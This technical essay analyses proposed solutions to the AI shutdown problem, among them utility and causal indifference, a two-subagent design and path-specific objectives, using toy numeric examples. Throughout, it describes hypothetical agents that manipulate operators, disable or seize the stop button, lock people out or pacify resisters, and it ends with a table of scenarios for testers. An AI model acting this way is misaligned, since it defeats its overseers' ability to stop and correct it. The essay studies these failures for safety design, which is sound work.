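Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of that paper, gave a starker example in 2014. An agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that will press the button unless the ticket wins. Given that nobody presses the button, the ticket has won, so the plan looks as good as a certain jackpot. Because the odds of winning don't matter, such an agent can be drawn to extremely bad gambles.

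The agent also has an incentive to remove any existing arm that would press the button on heads. Soares and colleagues worry that if the programmers tend to shut the agent down when it receives what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers. An agent that can't reach the button can still get it pressed after any disappointment by committing itself to behave destructively in that case, since the programmers will then press it.

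Armstrong's original version avoids some of this because its event is random. Fallenstein examined a variant in which a press takes effect only if a signal gets through a wire that very occasionally fails. The correction applies only when somebody presses and the signal gets through. This agent gives a press its true probability, so it would expect one when the lamp came on. But it plans as if the signal will fail, so it would keep working. Fallenstein saw no way for the agent to manage the news as long as it couldn't affect the wire, although it would make terrible bets about the wire.

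Soares and colleagues noticed that their agent resembled one following evidential decision theory, which recommends choosing the action that would be the best evidence (and would have Cheryl skip her banana). They suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might cure it, and left the details for later. The obvious candidate is to replace conditioning with an intervention, so that the agent maximises

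E[N | do(unpressed); a].

do(unpressed) removes the arrow from the arm to the button, so in the planning model the button stays up even when the arm pushes it. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 whether or not the arm exists, so watching and building are both worth 5, and the agent would give up no utility to build an arm. The lottery ticket also keeps its real odds in the model.

The intervention has to cover the unpressed case as well as the compensation for a press. Suppose a designer leaves unpressed rounds as they are and, after a press, gives the agent E[N | do(unpressed); a], averaged over both results of the coin. With the arm in place, heads still brings 10, while tails leads to a press and compensation of 5. The arm is therefore worth 7.5, against 5 for watching, so the agent still builds it. To remove this incentive while leaving unpressed rounds as they are, the designer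 would have to make the compensation depend on how the coin landed, giving 0 for a press after tails.

### Ignoring one channel

An agent that plans only under do(unpressed) is still unprepared for a press. Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* develops a more general objective from an idea of Chris Olah's. The agent maximises its utility but ignores any effect its action has through a chosen quantity X, such as the state of the button or the program that calculates its reward.

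The difficulty is deciding what X should be in the planning model, since its real value depends on what the agent does. The objective takes it from the agent's own behaviour. Let d be a probability distribution over actions. First, work out how likely each value of X is if the agent really acts according to d. Then hold those probabilities fixed and score every alternative distribution d′ as if it had no effect on them:

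score(d′, given d) = Σ P(x | d) × E[utility | do(X = x), d′].

The distribution d is optimal if no alternative scores higher given the button probabilities that d produces, which makes d a fixed point. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also underlies the standard proof that games have Nash equilibria, guarantees that such a distribution exists, though it may have to be a mixture of actions.

A small game shows how this works. The agent can take one of four actions, and its score depends on the action and the button:

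| Action | What really happens to the button | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

No action is optimal. If the agent shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making 10 paperclips would have been better given an unpressed button. If it makes 10 paperclips, the humans press the button, and shutting down would have been better given a press. If the button will be pressed anyway, the agent does better to shut down than to press it, and if it won't be pressed, the agent does better to make 10 paperclips than to destroy it.

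Suppose instead that the agent makes 10 paperclips with probability p and otherwise shuts down. The probability of a press is then also p. In the planning model, shutting down is worth 10p and making paperclips is worth 10(1 − p), so both are worth 5 when p is 1/2. Pressing the button is worth 2.5 and destroying it is worth 4.5, so the agent does neither and takes each of the other two actions with probability 1/2.

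The agent acts on a press probability of 1/2, and the humans press half the time, so by the usual test it is perfectly calibrated. But its planning model treats the button as independent of its action, when in the world the action determines whether the humans press. The agent expects 5 points but always scores 0, because nobody has pressed when it shuts down and the humans press when it makes 10 paperclips. An ordinary planner would destroy the button and collect 9.

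A designer might accept that loss, since the purpose was to sever the link between action and button. But the lamp example shows that the design also severs the link between lamp and button, which was not intended. The fixed point automatically sets the weight on a press to 0.22, the rate at which the operator presses if the agent leaves the button alone. That weight would adjust if the operator's habits changed, but a single weight still applies to all rounds, so the agent continues when the lamp is on.

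Taylor also tried the objective on a game with ten steps. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for the rest of the game, press the button or destroy it. The humans press the button once there are 8 paperclips, if it still exists. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if the button is not pressed, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if it is. One optimal policy makes 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, then shuts down. This averages 7.5 paperclips and 2.5 steps shut down, so its value in the planning model is 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5.

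Another policy, which makes 7 paperclips half the time and 10 the other half, is equally good by this measure. In the rounds with 10, the agent keeps making paperclips after the humans press the button. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this, but couldn't find one that the agent would stick to on reflection. So the objective removes the agent's reason to tamper with the button, but doesn't reliably make the agent obey it.

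### Fixed weights for both cases

Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Taylor, is simpler. The designer chooses a weight w strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the policy that maximises

(1 − w) × E[normal reward | do(unpressed)] + w × E[shutdown reward | do(pressed)].

A policy here includes what the agent does after seeing whether the button was pressed. Under the best policy, the agent therefore does useful work if the button is not pressed and shuts down if it is, and its earlier actions have to serve both cases. Utility indifference, by contrast, gives weight only to the unpressed case.

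Giving positive weight to both a press and no press deals with the heavy machinery problem. Suppose leaving out the halt command gains 0.01 points if the button isn't pressed but loses 1,000 if it is. The utility-indifferent agent leaves the command out to gain the 0.01. A causally indifferent agent that gives a press weight w compares a gain of 0.01 × (1 − w) with a loss of 1,000w, and includes the command unless w is below about one in 100,000. Almost any weight gives the same answer, so the agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of the odds to behave well here.

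Carey and Everitt prove a version of this advantage. For utility indifference, they assume that the agent can still shut down when asked, whatever it did earlier. For causal indifference, they assume only that some obedient policy exists, because the agent will then choose its earlier actions to keep shutdown possible. Their guarantee for causal indifference is also stronger, because it covers any intervention that issues the command, while the one for utility indifference covers only commands that arise in the ordinary course of events.

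Both guarantees assume that an agent with no stake in the button will leave the human able to recognise when shutdown is needed and to ask for it. Carey and Everitt construct a case where this fails for both designs. In their example, the agent manipulates the operator because doing so brings it some reward in another way, even though it has no interest in the resulting command.

Their algorithm adds the two expected rewards without an explicit w. It can leave w out because doubling the weight on the pressed case has the same effect as doubling every shutdown reward. For the same reason, a designer can't read the agent's effective probability of a press from w alone. The relative scale of the two reward functions matters just as much, and if it changes during development, so does the agent's apparent confidence that nobody will press.

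A designer can imitate an intervention by adding a rare random event that alone sets the button, and having the agent plan only for cases where that event occurs. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor observes that such an agent ignores most of the actual probability, and so acts on strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. The version that ignores a channel has the same problems. Taylor would have preferred a design without causal counterfactuals, but was unsure whether one exists.

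### Two subagents that disagree about the button

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a design in which designers don't have to choose w directly. The AI contains two subagents with different utility functions, one for ordinary work and one for shutting down. The working subagent maximises its expected utility under do(unpressed), and the shutdown subagent maximises its own under do(pressed). Both use everything the AI has observed. They can negotiate and make binding contracts, but each has a veto. If they don't agree, the AI takes a default action.

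Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about how this AI would behave, in a setting with one action before the button and one after it.

The subagents will bet all their influence on the button. The working subagent will agree to hand over control if the button is pressed, since a press is impossible in its planning model. The shutdown subagent will agree to hand over control if the button is not pressed, since a press is certain in its planning model. Each expects to gain full control without giving anything up. When the button's state becomes known, the subagent that wins the bet takes control, so the AI shuts down if the button was pressed and keeps working if it wasn't.

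Before then, neither subagent will accept an action it considers worse than the default. The working subagent might want to build a machine that does the work and ignores the button, but the shutdown subagent would usually veto that because the machine would keep running after a press. So the AI should preserve its ability both to keep working and to shut down. The veto serves the same purpose as the positive weight on both cases in causal indifference.

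Their remaining claim, the one they were least confident of, is that the AI won't manipulate the button, because neither planning model contains anything that could cause or prevent a press. For instance, the AI might make bets with outsiders who have ordinary beliefs about the button, which would give it a reason to influence the button.

An early critic of the proposal argued that the subagents would conspire to control when the button is pressed, so that its state became better news for both of them. Suppose there are three equally likely scenarios. In the first the button is pressed, in the second it isn't, and both are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the AI gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the working subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. If the working subagent conditioned on the button being unpressed and the shutdown subagent conditioned on it being pressed,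 both would prefer that the AI leave it unpressed in the third scenario rather than press it. The working subagent's average over unpressed cases would rise from 0 to 3, and the shutdown subagent's average over pressed cases would rise from −3 to 0.

But the subagents intervene. Under do(unpressed), all three scenarios remain, so the working subagent expects 2 with or without the plan. The shutdown subagent expects −2 either way. Neither gains from the plan, and the critic agreed that the argument had assumed conditioning.

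One subagent acts on a press probability of 0 and the other on a probability of 1, and observations can't change either figure. The AI's overall behavior depends on how they bargain. Suppose both subagents use the original scores in the lamp example. If winding down is the default, the shutdown subagent compares −15 for continuing with 4 for winding down and vetoes continuing, so the AI winds down in every round. If continuing is the default, the working subagent compares 10 for continuing with 4 for winding down and vetoes winding down, so the AI continues in every round. The lamp makes no difference because neither subagent treats it as a sign of a press.

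Wentworth and Lorell recognised that the default matters this much. Doing nothing is the natural default, but then the shutdown subagent must be able to gain something by cooperating, or it will veto everything. They also left open how much bargaining power each subagent should have, and expected designers to want to give most of it to the working subagent.

A system that runs for longer needs more subagents. Their extension has one for each moment when somebody might first press the button, plus one for the case where nobody ever does. With only two, the bet could settle after the first chance to press. If nobody had pressed by then, the working subagent would control the AI from then on and would have the ordinary reasons to disable the button before the next chance.

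### Objections to acting on false probabilities

Thornley objected that the proposal requires each subagent to be very mistaken about the probability of shutdown at every step. It might be hard to keep a capable system that wrong about one thing, and the error might spread to its other beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this was a drawback.

Thornley also suspected that the vetoes would rule out long-term investment. If a plan brings a small loss now and a gain later, a subagent that is certain of an imminent shutdown expects only the loss. Wentworth replied that this depends on the shutdown subagent's utility function. If an investment takes 1 point from the working subagent now and gives it 10 in every later step, a subagent that cares only about a clean shutdown may lose nothing. That seems right, but it relies heavily on a utility function that nobody has yet written.

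Another critic argued that acting on false beliefs defeats the purpose of the shutdown problem, which was to make an agent safe without making it worse at its job. On this view, Soares and colleagues at least changed the utility function and left the beliefs alone. Wentworth answered the general worry about strange beliefs by noting that any agent that follows causal decision theory plans in a model where its own choice has no causes, while knowing that it does. The intervention is part of how the agent plans, and its actual beliefs can stay accurate. He expected the apparent probability that the AI as a whole assigns to a button press to reflect mainly the subagents' relative bargaining power rather than the evidence.

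That answer resolves Thornley's worry about errors spreading through the world model, if designers can keep the two models separate. It doesn't resolve the complaint about performance. Theorem 13 shows that an accurate agent with an altered reward can behave exactly like a deluded one, so moving the error from the beliefs into the planning doesn't change the behaviour. The comparison with causal decision theory is also weaker than it looks, because Cheryl chose her own banana, but the operator, rather than the agent, sets the button.

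### Condition or intervene

The variant with no lamp, where a fault spoils the output, shows both errors at once. Let the agent attach a fault detector to the button, so that it presses stop whenever the operator misses a fault. These are the values of continuing, with and without the detector:

| How the agent values continuing | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on no press | 9.74 | 10 |
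| Intervening, do(unpressed) | 8 | 8 |
| Real average score | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The agent that conditions correctly estimates that 97.4% of unstopped runs are sound, since the operator stops most faulty runs, and it values unstopped runs accordingly. But it will give up as much as 0.26 points for the detector, which turns the remaining 2.6% into stopped runs and so removes them from the agent's average. On the real scores, each of those stops changes a result from 0 to −15.

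The agent whose objective uses a causal intervention won't give up anything for the detector. But it also no longer treats the lack of a stop as evidence that a run is sound, so it plans as if only 80% of unstopped runs were sound.

A designer who uses either operation on the whole button must therefore choose between keeping the button's correlation with its causes and removing the agent's reason to manipulate it. If the agent is capable, the error from conditioning is probably more dangerous, because the agent can enlarge the error and raise its score by turning more bad outcomes into presses. An agent that intervenes can't raise its score this way, since nothing it does changes the weight on a press.

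## Test: does the agent heed warning signs and protect the people upstream?

A wrong effective probability does no harm until it changes what the agent does. A reply to Taylor's post on ignoring a channel gives a small example where it does. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Somebody then presses the button if the coin landed heads and leaves it alone if it landed tails. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and any other combination is worth nothing.

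The agent can't affect the coin or the button, so it has nothing to manipulate. The best policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. Under Taylor's objective, the agent makes paperclips every time, for an average of 1.5.

This happens because the objective takes the overall rate of presses, 1/2, and applies it whatever the coin shows. In the planning model, half of all heads come with an unpressed button, so an agent that follows the coin makes the wrong item half the time. The score depends only on how often the agent makes each item:

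score = 1/2 × P(paperclip) × 3 + 1/2 × P(staple) × 2.

| Policy | Score in the planning model | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 1.25 | 0 |
| Always a staple | 1 | 1 |

So the objective gives the best and worst policies the same score. If the two items had equal rewards, all four policies would tie, and the agent could follow the coin but would have no reason to. The weight already matches the real rate of presses, so adjusting it to match that rate doesn't help.

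Another participant in the discussion thought this was the behaviour everyone wanted. The agent is supposed to ignore effects through the button, and the coin matters only through the button, so the agent should ignore the coin. The participant who proposed the example replied that it showed the need for a further requirement, that the agent should respond to signs of a coming press without trying to influence the press. That seems to me to be what designers want, since the agent doesn't cause the coin's effect on the button.

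The same discussion describes a more realistic version, in which people visibly reach for the button several turns before they press it. Their decision depends on things like lightning striking the agent or the agent making too many paperclips. A well-built agent would take the reaching as a sign that its goal was wrong and start shutting down safely before it did more damage. The person who proposed the example didn't know whether any design could do this robustly. Taylor apparently knew of one that did, but the agent would not keep that design's objective on reflection.

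*Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes a cauldron-filling agent whose designer has cut the stop button off from its causes and set it to "pressed" with probability 1/2. The agent ignores a human hand moving towards the button, then switches off when it sees the button go down. That may be good enough for filling cauldrons, but an agent carrying a heavy load would do better to put the load down when it saw the hand.

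### What ignoring the lamp costs

In the lamp example, the planner with a fixed weight of 0.22 continues even when the lamp is on, although continuing is then worth 16.5 points less than winding down. The lamp is on in a fifth of rounds, so the planner loses an average of 3.3 points a round. It earns 4.5, compared with 7.8 for the best policy that leaves the button alone. With a weight high enough to make it wind down every time, it would earn only 4, so no fixed weight can earn more than 4.5.

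The planner expects to average 4.5 points, and it does, because its errors with the lamp on and off cancel. Comparing its expected and actual scores over many rounds would therefore reveal nothing wrong. The tester has to separate the rounds by what the agent saw, as in a calibration audit.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that concern about shutdown has led to technical solutions with a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. In the lamp example, an ordinary planner that disables the button earns 9 points, so leaving the button alone loses at least 1.2 points a round, which the designer presumably accepted. The rest of the tax, 3.3 points, comes from the collateral cut, which doesn't protect the button any further.

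These scores leave out the operator's interests, which also suffer under the fixed-weight planner. If the agent heeds the lamp, the operator has to stop it in the middle of its work in only 4% of rounds, when there is a press without a fault. The fixed-weight planner has to be stopped mid-work in 22% of rounds. In another 2% of rounds, the operator misses a fault. An agent that heeds the lamp has already wound down by then, but the fixed-weight planner carries on with a faulty machine and nobody stops it.

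An agent can heed warning signs and still disobey. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever that would be better for the human, given what the human can observe. In their example, a chatbot can meet this definition by manipulating the user and then doing the opposite of whatever the user asks. It can still work out from the distorted request what the user wanted, so it shuts down at the right times. But if the user's values changed and they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still do the opposite of what they asked. A tester therefore has to check that the agent both responds to signs of a press and obeys the press itself.

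### The agent looks after the wire and neglects the people

Intervening on the button also changes which parts of the world the agent has a reason to maintain. It still needs to know whether the button is pressed, so it cares about the wires and sensors that carry this information. Suppose it has to choose between working and shutting down after the button is set, and the right choice is worth 10 while the wrong one is worth 0. Without a reading, it would bet on the likelier state. A perfect reading is therefore worth

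10 × min(w, 1 − w),

which is 5 points if w is 0.5, 2.2 if w is 0.22, and nothing if w is 0.

With the button set to 50/50, the cauldron agent will accept a small loss to find out the button's state, or to fix a broken circuit that the button needs to work. If the designer sets the button to "not pressed" instead, the repair has no value to the agent. According to a comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a designer could give "pressed" a weight near zero by accident. Suppose the weight comes from a reference policy, such as acting at random, and people wouldn't press the button on an agent that acted at random. The real agent then plans as if nobody will press the button, and makes no effort to check it.

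The design with two subagents does better on this test. In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's *A shutdown problem proposal*, Wentworth explained that the AI would interfere with the button's signal only to make it more accurate. Each subagent plans as if the button will end up in the state it wants, so a misread signal can only hurt that subagent. He expected copies of the AI to respect the signal too.

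The people and events upstream of the button get no such protection, because the planning model assumes they have no effect on whether it is pressed. One commenter asked whether the shutdown subagent would veto removing the button, and Wentworth agreed that it wouldn't, since it plans as if the button will be pressed regardless. The button survives only if the working subagent leaves it in place. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledged that their proposal doesn't try to make the AI maintain the button or protect its operators. If the AI kills the operators as a side effect of something else, "it doesn't particularly care".

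The critic who had suspected the subagents of conspiring raised a worse possibility, that the AI's concern for the readout could lead it to act against the operators. People can cut wires or stand between the button and a camera, so both subagents would prefer the button to be in a vault with plenty of sensors and no humans. Suppose people in the room cause a misreading in 1% of rounds, and each misreading loses 10 points. Keeping them out then gains an average of 0.1 points a round. In the planning model the button works just as well inside the vault, but in reality nobody can get in to press it. The veto doesn't prevent this, because both subagents benefit from keeping people out.

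A designer can extend the protected part of the chain by intervening further upstream. In *Stop button*, the intervention sets whether people want to stop the AI, rather than whether anyone presses the button. The AI trains in some models where people are certain to want it stopped and others where they are certain not to. In the models where they want it stopped, it earns reward if somebody presses the button and it shuts down.

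A critic imagined this AI setting up something horrifying, noticing that people now wanted to stop it, and locking every door that led to the button because it reasoned that their wish had ordinary causes and so didn't count. The post's author replied that the AI would have no special way to tell a wish set by intervention from any other. Locking the doors would lower its reward in every model where people wanted it stopped, so training would discourage this. The critic was unconvinced, because an AI trained only in cases where an intervention fixed people's wishes might notice that this was no longer true in the real world, and then the training would guarantee very little.

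If the author is right, the AI has a reason to keep the doors open and the wires intact, and presumably to keep people physically able to reach the button. But it has no reason to tell them what it is doing, because in its planning model, whether people want to stop it doesn't depend on what they know.

### Operators who can still judge

Carey and Everitt define a standard, "shutdown instructability", that covers this gap. An agent meets it if three conditions hold:

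- **Obedience:** if an intervention makes the human request shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed has a lower expected value for them than shutting it down, given what they can observe.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral outcome.

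Caution is required because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Vigilance depends on the human as well as the agent, so an agent can meet the standard with one operator but not another.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has an expected value of at least zero for the human. When proceeding would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the agent proceeds only when that is at least as good as shutting down. It therefore does at least as well on average as an agent that always shuts down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

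Their guarantee for causal indifference assumes vigilance, and their counterexample shows how that assumption can fail. In it, a human is equally likely to want the agent running or shut down, and will ask for what they want if the agent leaves them alone. If the agent manipulates them, a human who wants it shut down fails to ask half the time. Manipulation also earns the agent a small bonus if it keeps running. A causally indifferent agent ignores how manipulation affects the human's request, so it manipulates the human to get the bonus, however small. It then obeys whatever request it receives.

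Suppose a running agent is worth 1 to a human who wants it running and −4 to one who doesn't. Without manipulation, the average value is 0.5. With manipulation, the agent runs in a quarter of cases when the human wants it shut down, and the average falls to 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5, so the human would be better off without the agent.

Carey and Everitt propose maximising reward only over policies that meet all three conditions. This is hard to apply because vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what the human really values, and a designer who could write that down could just tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. They expect some existing methods to fall short because the proof requires vigilance with probability 1. An operator who sees ten faults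 that call for a stop but presses the stop button for only nine does not meet this requirement.

### Which failures would accurate probabilities fix?

We can separate the two kinds of failure by imagining an agent that uses the correct probability of a press, given everything it has observed, but still ignores its own influence on the button. Such an agent could earn 7.8 in the lamp example. If a failure disappears with this agent, false probabilities caused it; otherwise, indifference did.

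This agent heeds the lamp, but it would take a shortcut that locks the operator out of the control room if doing so saved 0.1 points, because it plans as if the operator will press the button just as often either way. It wouldn't give up 0.1 points to tell the operator about faults, even though the operator would then stop missing one in ten. It would also manipulate the human in Carey and Everitt's example, since the bonus doesn't depend on getting the odds of a request wrong. And it wouldn't avoid stepping on a button left on the floor, which *Stop buttons and causal graphs* notes as a quirk of the cauldron agent.

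By contrast, correct probabilities would fix a problem Taylor describes in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. In some of the rare cases her agent plans for, where a random event alone sets the button, people try to press it, find that it won't move, and resort to other means, such as bombs. The agent therefore has a reason to stop them from resisting, perhaps by psychologically manipulating them. Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button failed, but thought this brittle and unrealistic.

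In the lamp example, the operator tries to press the button in 22% of rounds. The button works, so these attempts lead to a stop. Under do(unpressed), every attempt instead leaves the operator frustrated. If the agent would lose 5 points from resistance, and it gives the unpressed case a weight of 0.78, it will give up as much as 0.78 × 0.22 × 5 = 0.86 points a round to prevent the resistance. An agent with correct probabilities would give up almost nothing, because the button almost never fails.

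Whether neglecting the operators counts as a failure depends on the definition of the problem. Thorstad notes that Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to tolerate shutdown, avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. His own, narrower definition omits the last two requirements. An agent that locks the operator out to save 0.1 points isn't trying to prevent a press, so it arguably satisfies that part of Thornley's definition. But it doesn't meet another description Thornley has given of the task, which is to design a useful agent that leaves the button "operational and within our control".

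Adding a reward for looking after the operators has limits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the corrigibility criteria it takes from Soares and colleagues across a broad class of problems, if the agent simply maximises the discounted sum of that reward. In these problems, the agent can switch itself off and earn nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it permanently receives more than twice the normal maximum. The result doesn't rule out a reward that works in one particular problem, and it doesn't depend on the agent having false beliefs.

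### Scenarios for a tester

An indifferent agent may behave well when good behaviour is free, so each of these scenarios should make good behaviour slightly costly.

| Scenario | Failure to look for | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A warning lamp lights before a likely press | The agent carries on as usual | False probabilities |
| Somebody reaches for the button during a delicate task | The agent makes nothing safe until the press | False probabilities |
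| Operators would resist if the button failed, which it rarely does | The agent works to pacify them in advance | False probabilities |
| The circuit that carries the button's signal breaks | The agent leaves it broken | False probabilities, with a weight near zero on a press |
| The fastest route locks operators out | The agent takes it | Indifference |
| Operators don't know about a fault | The agent doesn't tell them | Indifference |
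| Manipulating operators brings an unrelated reward | The agent manipulates them | Indifference |
| People sometimes block the camera that reads the button | The agent keeps them out of the room | Indifference, combined with a need for accurate readings |

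## Designs that cut only the agent's own influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to define an agent that heeds warning signs but ignores its own influence on the button. The agent's objective counts only those effects of an action that travel along causal paths the designer permits. The designer forbids every path that runs from the action through the button and leaves the button's other causes in place. The agent can therefore still anticipate presses that come from those other causes, but it can't foresee any press that it provokes.

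### Holding the button where it would have been

Farquhar and colleagues were mainly worried about "delicate" state, their term for parts of the world that are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their main example is the preferences of people who use a recommender system. The system gets more clicks if its users become more predictable, and a better reward is hard to write because the designer would have to decide which preferences people ought to have. Other things, such as a stop button, are delicate because the agent can escape the penalty for changing them. A threat to stop the agent is useless once the agent has disabled the button.

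The objective builds on the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. For a stop button, the calculation goes like this:

1. Draw the real graph and forbid the paths from the action that run through the button.
2. Pick a default action, such as working normally and leaving the button alone.
3. Run the model with the default action and record what the button does.
4. Run it again with the action under consideration and the same noise. Wherever a rule takes the button as an input, give it the recorded value.
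5. Subtract the payoff of the first run from the payoff of the second.

The noise is everything the graph leaves to chance, such as whether the machine has a fault and how alert the operator is. Using the same noise in both runs means they describe the same round. If the agent doesn't know the noise, it averages over the possibilities that fit its observations.

Let a be the action under consideration, ā the default action, ε the noise and Z the protected variable. The agent also needs a policy π for its later actions, and Farquhar and colleagues use the one it currently expects to follow. By their Proposition 1, the objective is equal, apart from a constant, to

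U(a, π, Z_ā; ε),

which is the total payoff when the agent takes a now and follows π later, while Z takes the value it would have had under ā. The constant is the payoff of the default action. It is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action comes out best.

The proof is short. In the edited graph, no chain of arrows runs from the action to Z, so by the shortcut that Everitt and colleagues proved, the agent has no control incentive over Z. When there are several steps, the designer also has to cut the arrows from the rest of the world into later values of Z, because the agent could otherwise reach Z by a detour. This looks like the collateral cut again, but those arrows are still present in the third step, where the model works out what Z would have been. The operator in that run still responds to faults. (Causal indifference is the special case in which the designer skips that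 run and writes in a fixed weight.)

### The lamp works again

In the lamp example, let the default action be to continue normally. The operator then presses in 90% of rounds with the lamp on and 5% of rounds with it off, and the agent uses those probabilities to score every plan:

| Plan | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −12.5 | 8.75 |
| Wind down | 4 | 4 |
| Disable the button, then continue | −13.5 | 7.75 |

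Disabling the button now only loses the agent a point. The agent winds down when the lamp is on, continues when it is off, and earns 7.8, the most it can get without touching the button. It also solves the game with the coin, the paperclip and the staple. After heads, the button would be pressed whatever the agent did, so the agent makes a paperclip and averages the full 2.5.

Lost diagnosis also disappears. In the variant with no lamp, where a fault spoils the output, each recorded button value comes from a round that had either a particular fault or none, so the model still reflects that the operator tends to stop bad runs. The agent correctly values continuing at 4.3. It gives the same value with the detector that turns missed faults into stops, so unlike the agent that conditions on the button, it won't pay for the detector.

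### Presses that the agent provokes

With the detector attached, continuing is worth 4.0, but the agent values it at 4.3 because it leaves out the extra stops caused by its own action. The error is small in this example but can be much larger.

Suppose the agent in the lamp example can also rush, which scores 14 if the operator doesn't stop it and −15 if the operator does. Rushing alarms people, so in fault-free runs it raises the probability of a press from 0.05 to 0.6. In faulty runs the probability stays at 0.9. With the lamp off, the agent values rushing at 0.95 × 14 − 0.05 × 15 = 12.55, but the true value is 0.4 × 14 − 0.6 × 15 = −3.4.

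| Plan with the lamp off | Value to the agent | Real probability of a press | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 8.75 | 0.05 | 8.75 |
| Wind down | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Rush | 12.55 | 0.6 | −3.4 |
| Disable the button, then continue | 7.75 | 0 | 9 |
| Disable the button, then rush | 11.55 | 0 | 13 |

So the agent rushes whenever the lamp is off. It expects to average 10.84 points a round but averages −1.92. Its choice to rush rather than wind down implies an effective probability below about 0.34 for a press that happens 60% of the time. It still does better than the causally indifferent agent with a weight of 0.22, which also rushes when the lamp is on and averages −5.14.

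The agent overvalues rushing by 15.95 points, which is the change in the probability of a press (0.55) multiplied by the 29 points a rushing agent loses from a press. A designer can use the same product to look for similar errors in a larger system. The error is zero for any action that doesn't change the probability of a press, and largest where profitable, ordinary-looking work upsets the operator. An auditor can find the error by grouping rounds by both what the agent saw and what it did.

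It is hard to see how a designer could remove this error and keep the benefit. An accurate planner doesn't rush because it wants to avoid a button press, and it disables the button for the same reason.

One patch counts a round as stopped if the operator would have pressed under the default action or actually presses, but it leads the agent to disable the button. Continuing scores 8.75 under this patch, and disabling the button first still gains nothing. Rushing scores −3.4, but disabling the button and then rushing scores 11.55, because the disabled button prevents the extra presses.

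In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) says that an agent has an "impact incentive" on a variable if its objective leads it to influence that variable, whether as a means to its goal or only as a side effect. A path-specific objective removes the influence that serves as a means but leaves the side effects. For example, the rushing agent has no interest in whether anybody presses the button, but it causes presses in more than half of its fault-free rounds.

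### What counts as the default

The default action determines which press probability the agent uses, so a poor choice can bring back old problems. These are the results for four defaults in the lamp example, all with the lamp off:

| Default action | Press probability the agent uses | What the agent does | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or wind down | 0.05 | Rushes | −3.4 |
| Rush | 0.6 | Winds down | 4 |
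| Disable the button | 0 | Rushes | −3.4 |
| The agent's own policy | 0.34 | Rushes 54% of the time, otherwise winds down | 0.03 |

The worst of these defaults is "disable the button", because the agent then also rushes when the lamp is on. None of these defaults leads the agent to continue, although continuing is actually worth 8.75. If both plans face the same press probability p, rushing beats continuing by 4(1 − p).

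In the bottom row, the default is whatever the agent tends to do, as in Taylor's objective, except that the agent takes account of the lamp. Its press probability matches the real frequency, but its gains and losses nearly cancel. This kind of default is also hard to work out over several steps. In Taylor's ten-step game, making 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half looked optimal, with a value of 5. A participant in the discussion of *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* noticed that an agent that can see the button does better. It can make 8 paperclips, look at the button, and make 2 more if nobody has pressed it, which is worth 6 at the same odds. Another participant calculated that the agent should shut down immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise keep going until somebody presses the button. That policy is worth about 5.6 in the planning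 model and about 1.1 in reality.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer to take the default from outside the agent's current policy. They call the distribution of Z under the default its "natural distribution", and suggest three ways to estimate it. The most principled is a policy baseline, where the designer chooses a trustworthy policy and simulates how Z would change under it. If that isn't possible, a state baseline uses a rule for how Z tends to change by itself. The simplest method is to fix Z at its present value, which works if Z was unlikely to change much. In each case, the estimate must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's action, or the control incentive returns.

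Fixing Z at its current value may be reasonable for somebody's political opinions, but it is a bad choice for a stop button. The button is unpressed when the agent makes its plan, so the agent would plan as if it will stay unpressed and carry on even when the warning lamp is lit. A state baseline works only if its rule takes such warning signs into account. A designer can therefore adopt a path-specific objective and still cut influences other than the agent's by using a crude estimate of Z's natural distribution.

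### Starting again from what has happened

All three estimates begin from the current state of the world, so the agent gets a new default at every step. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them, while an agent whose objective fixes the person's position takes the long way, because in its planning model pushing doesn't clear the path.

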